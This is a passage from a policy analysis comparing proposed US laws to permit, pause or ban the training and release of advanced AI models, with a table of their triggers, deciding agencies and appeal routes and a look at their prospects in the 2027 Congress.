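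Voluntary restraint can still have large effects. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But OpenAI made both decisions itself and could have reversed either without anyone's approval.

### Permission to develop

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would give the government the strongest powers to block a model. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

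*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies would need a permit to work on advanced AI after the pause. They would have to give the head of the new agency complete access to their computer systems and buildings. The same official would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology changed.

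*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An official could argue that the best models on sale today already do that. The definition in S. 2938 is narrower because a system must also work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The difference matters because S. 2938 only orders a study, while under the ban a person could go to prison for up to 20 years and a company could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

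The pause also gives government inaction the same effect as a refusal. If Congress created the agency but gave it too little money to write rules, the pause would continue. Supporters may see this as a safeguard against a weak regulator. But a delay in hiring could also stop the work of every company at the frontier, including safety work that requires training new models.

Northfield would have needed a permit before it started training Larch in January. Like the board in *Certified Safe*, officials would have had to judge the model in advance, but the line between what is allowed and what is criminal would have been far vaguer.

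### The powers compared

| | Trigger | What the government could stop | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | Release, if the developer does not take part in testing | Energy Department | Taking part and handing over materials | No special procedure |
| Lieu–Moran bill | An emergency, such as loss of control | Operation of the model | Department of Homeland Security | Detailed rules left to the cybersecurity agency | None described by Roll Call |
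| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations and an imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or release | Commerce Secretary | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage at risk | Hearing, then federal court |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Most advanced capabilities | Release | The government; details under negotiation | Judged unsafe | Federal court |
| Third Way proposal | Amount of training and capability | Release | CAISI or licensed auditors | Safe to release | Not specified |
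| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI, as the agency defines it | Development and release | New cabinet-level agency | The agency's rules; superintelligence always banned | None described in the sponsors' summary |

Under the Lieu–Moran bill and the FRONTIER Act, a company can release a model unless the government acts to stop it, so an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through. Third Way's proposal and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act require the company to wait for the government to act, so an understaffed agency would hold up safe models.

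### What happens in January 2027

None of the bills had become law by early December. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley introduced it, and its sponsors were still asking for a vote a year later. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had wanted a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats will take control of Congress in January after an election many have called a "blue tidal wave" (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

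If the Lieu–Moran bill, the superintelligence ban or any other bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Senate negotiators would lose less because they had only a draft, but they would be negotiating with a different majority.

The new majority may not favour the strictest bill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the party to make a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence its top priorities on the first day, but Wilkins doubts that more moderate Democrats will support the ban. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan committee on AI, which would probably take longer to produce a law.

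Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", so he is unlikely to support a permit system. The FRONTIER Act would require less of companies, but it would also limit the president's power to restrict models. That might give Trump a reason to oppose it, even though the Fable ban showed he was willing to use that power.

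Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects more oversight in the coming year and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. A committee could start by demanding the text of the White House's August framework, which would at least show what the government now asks of companies before they release a model.
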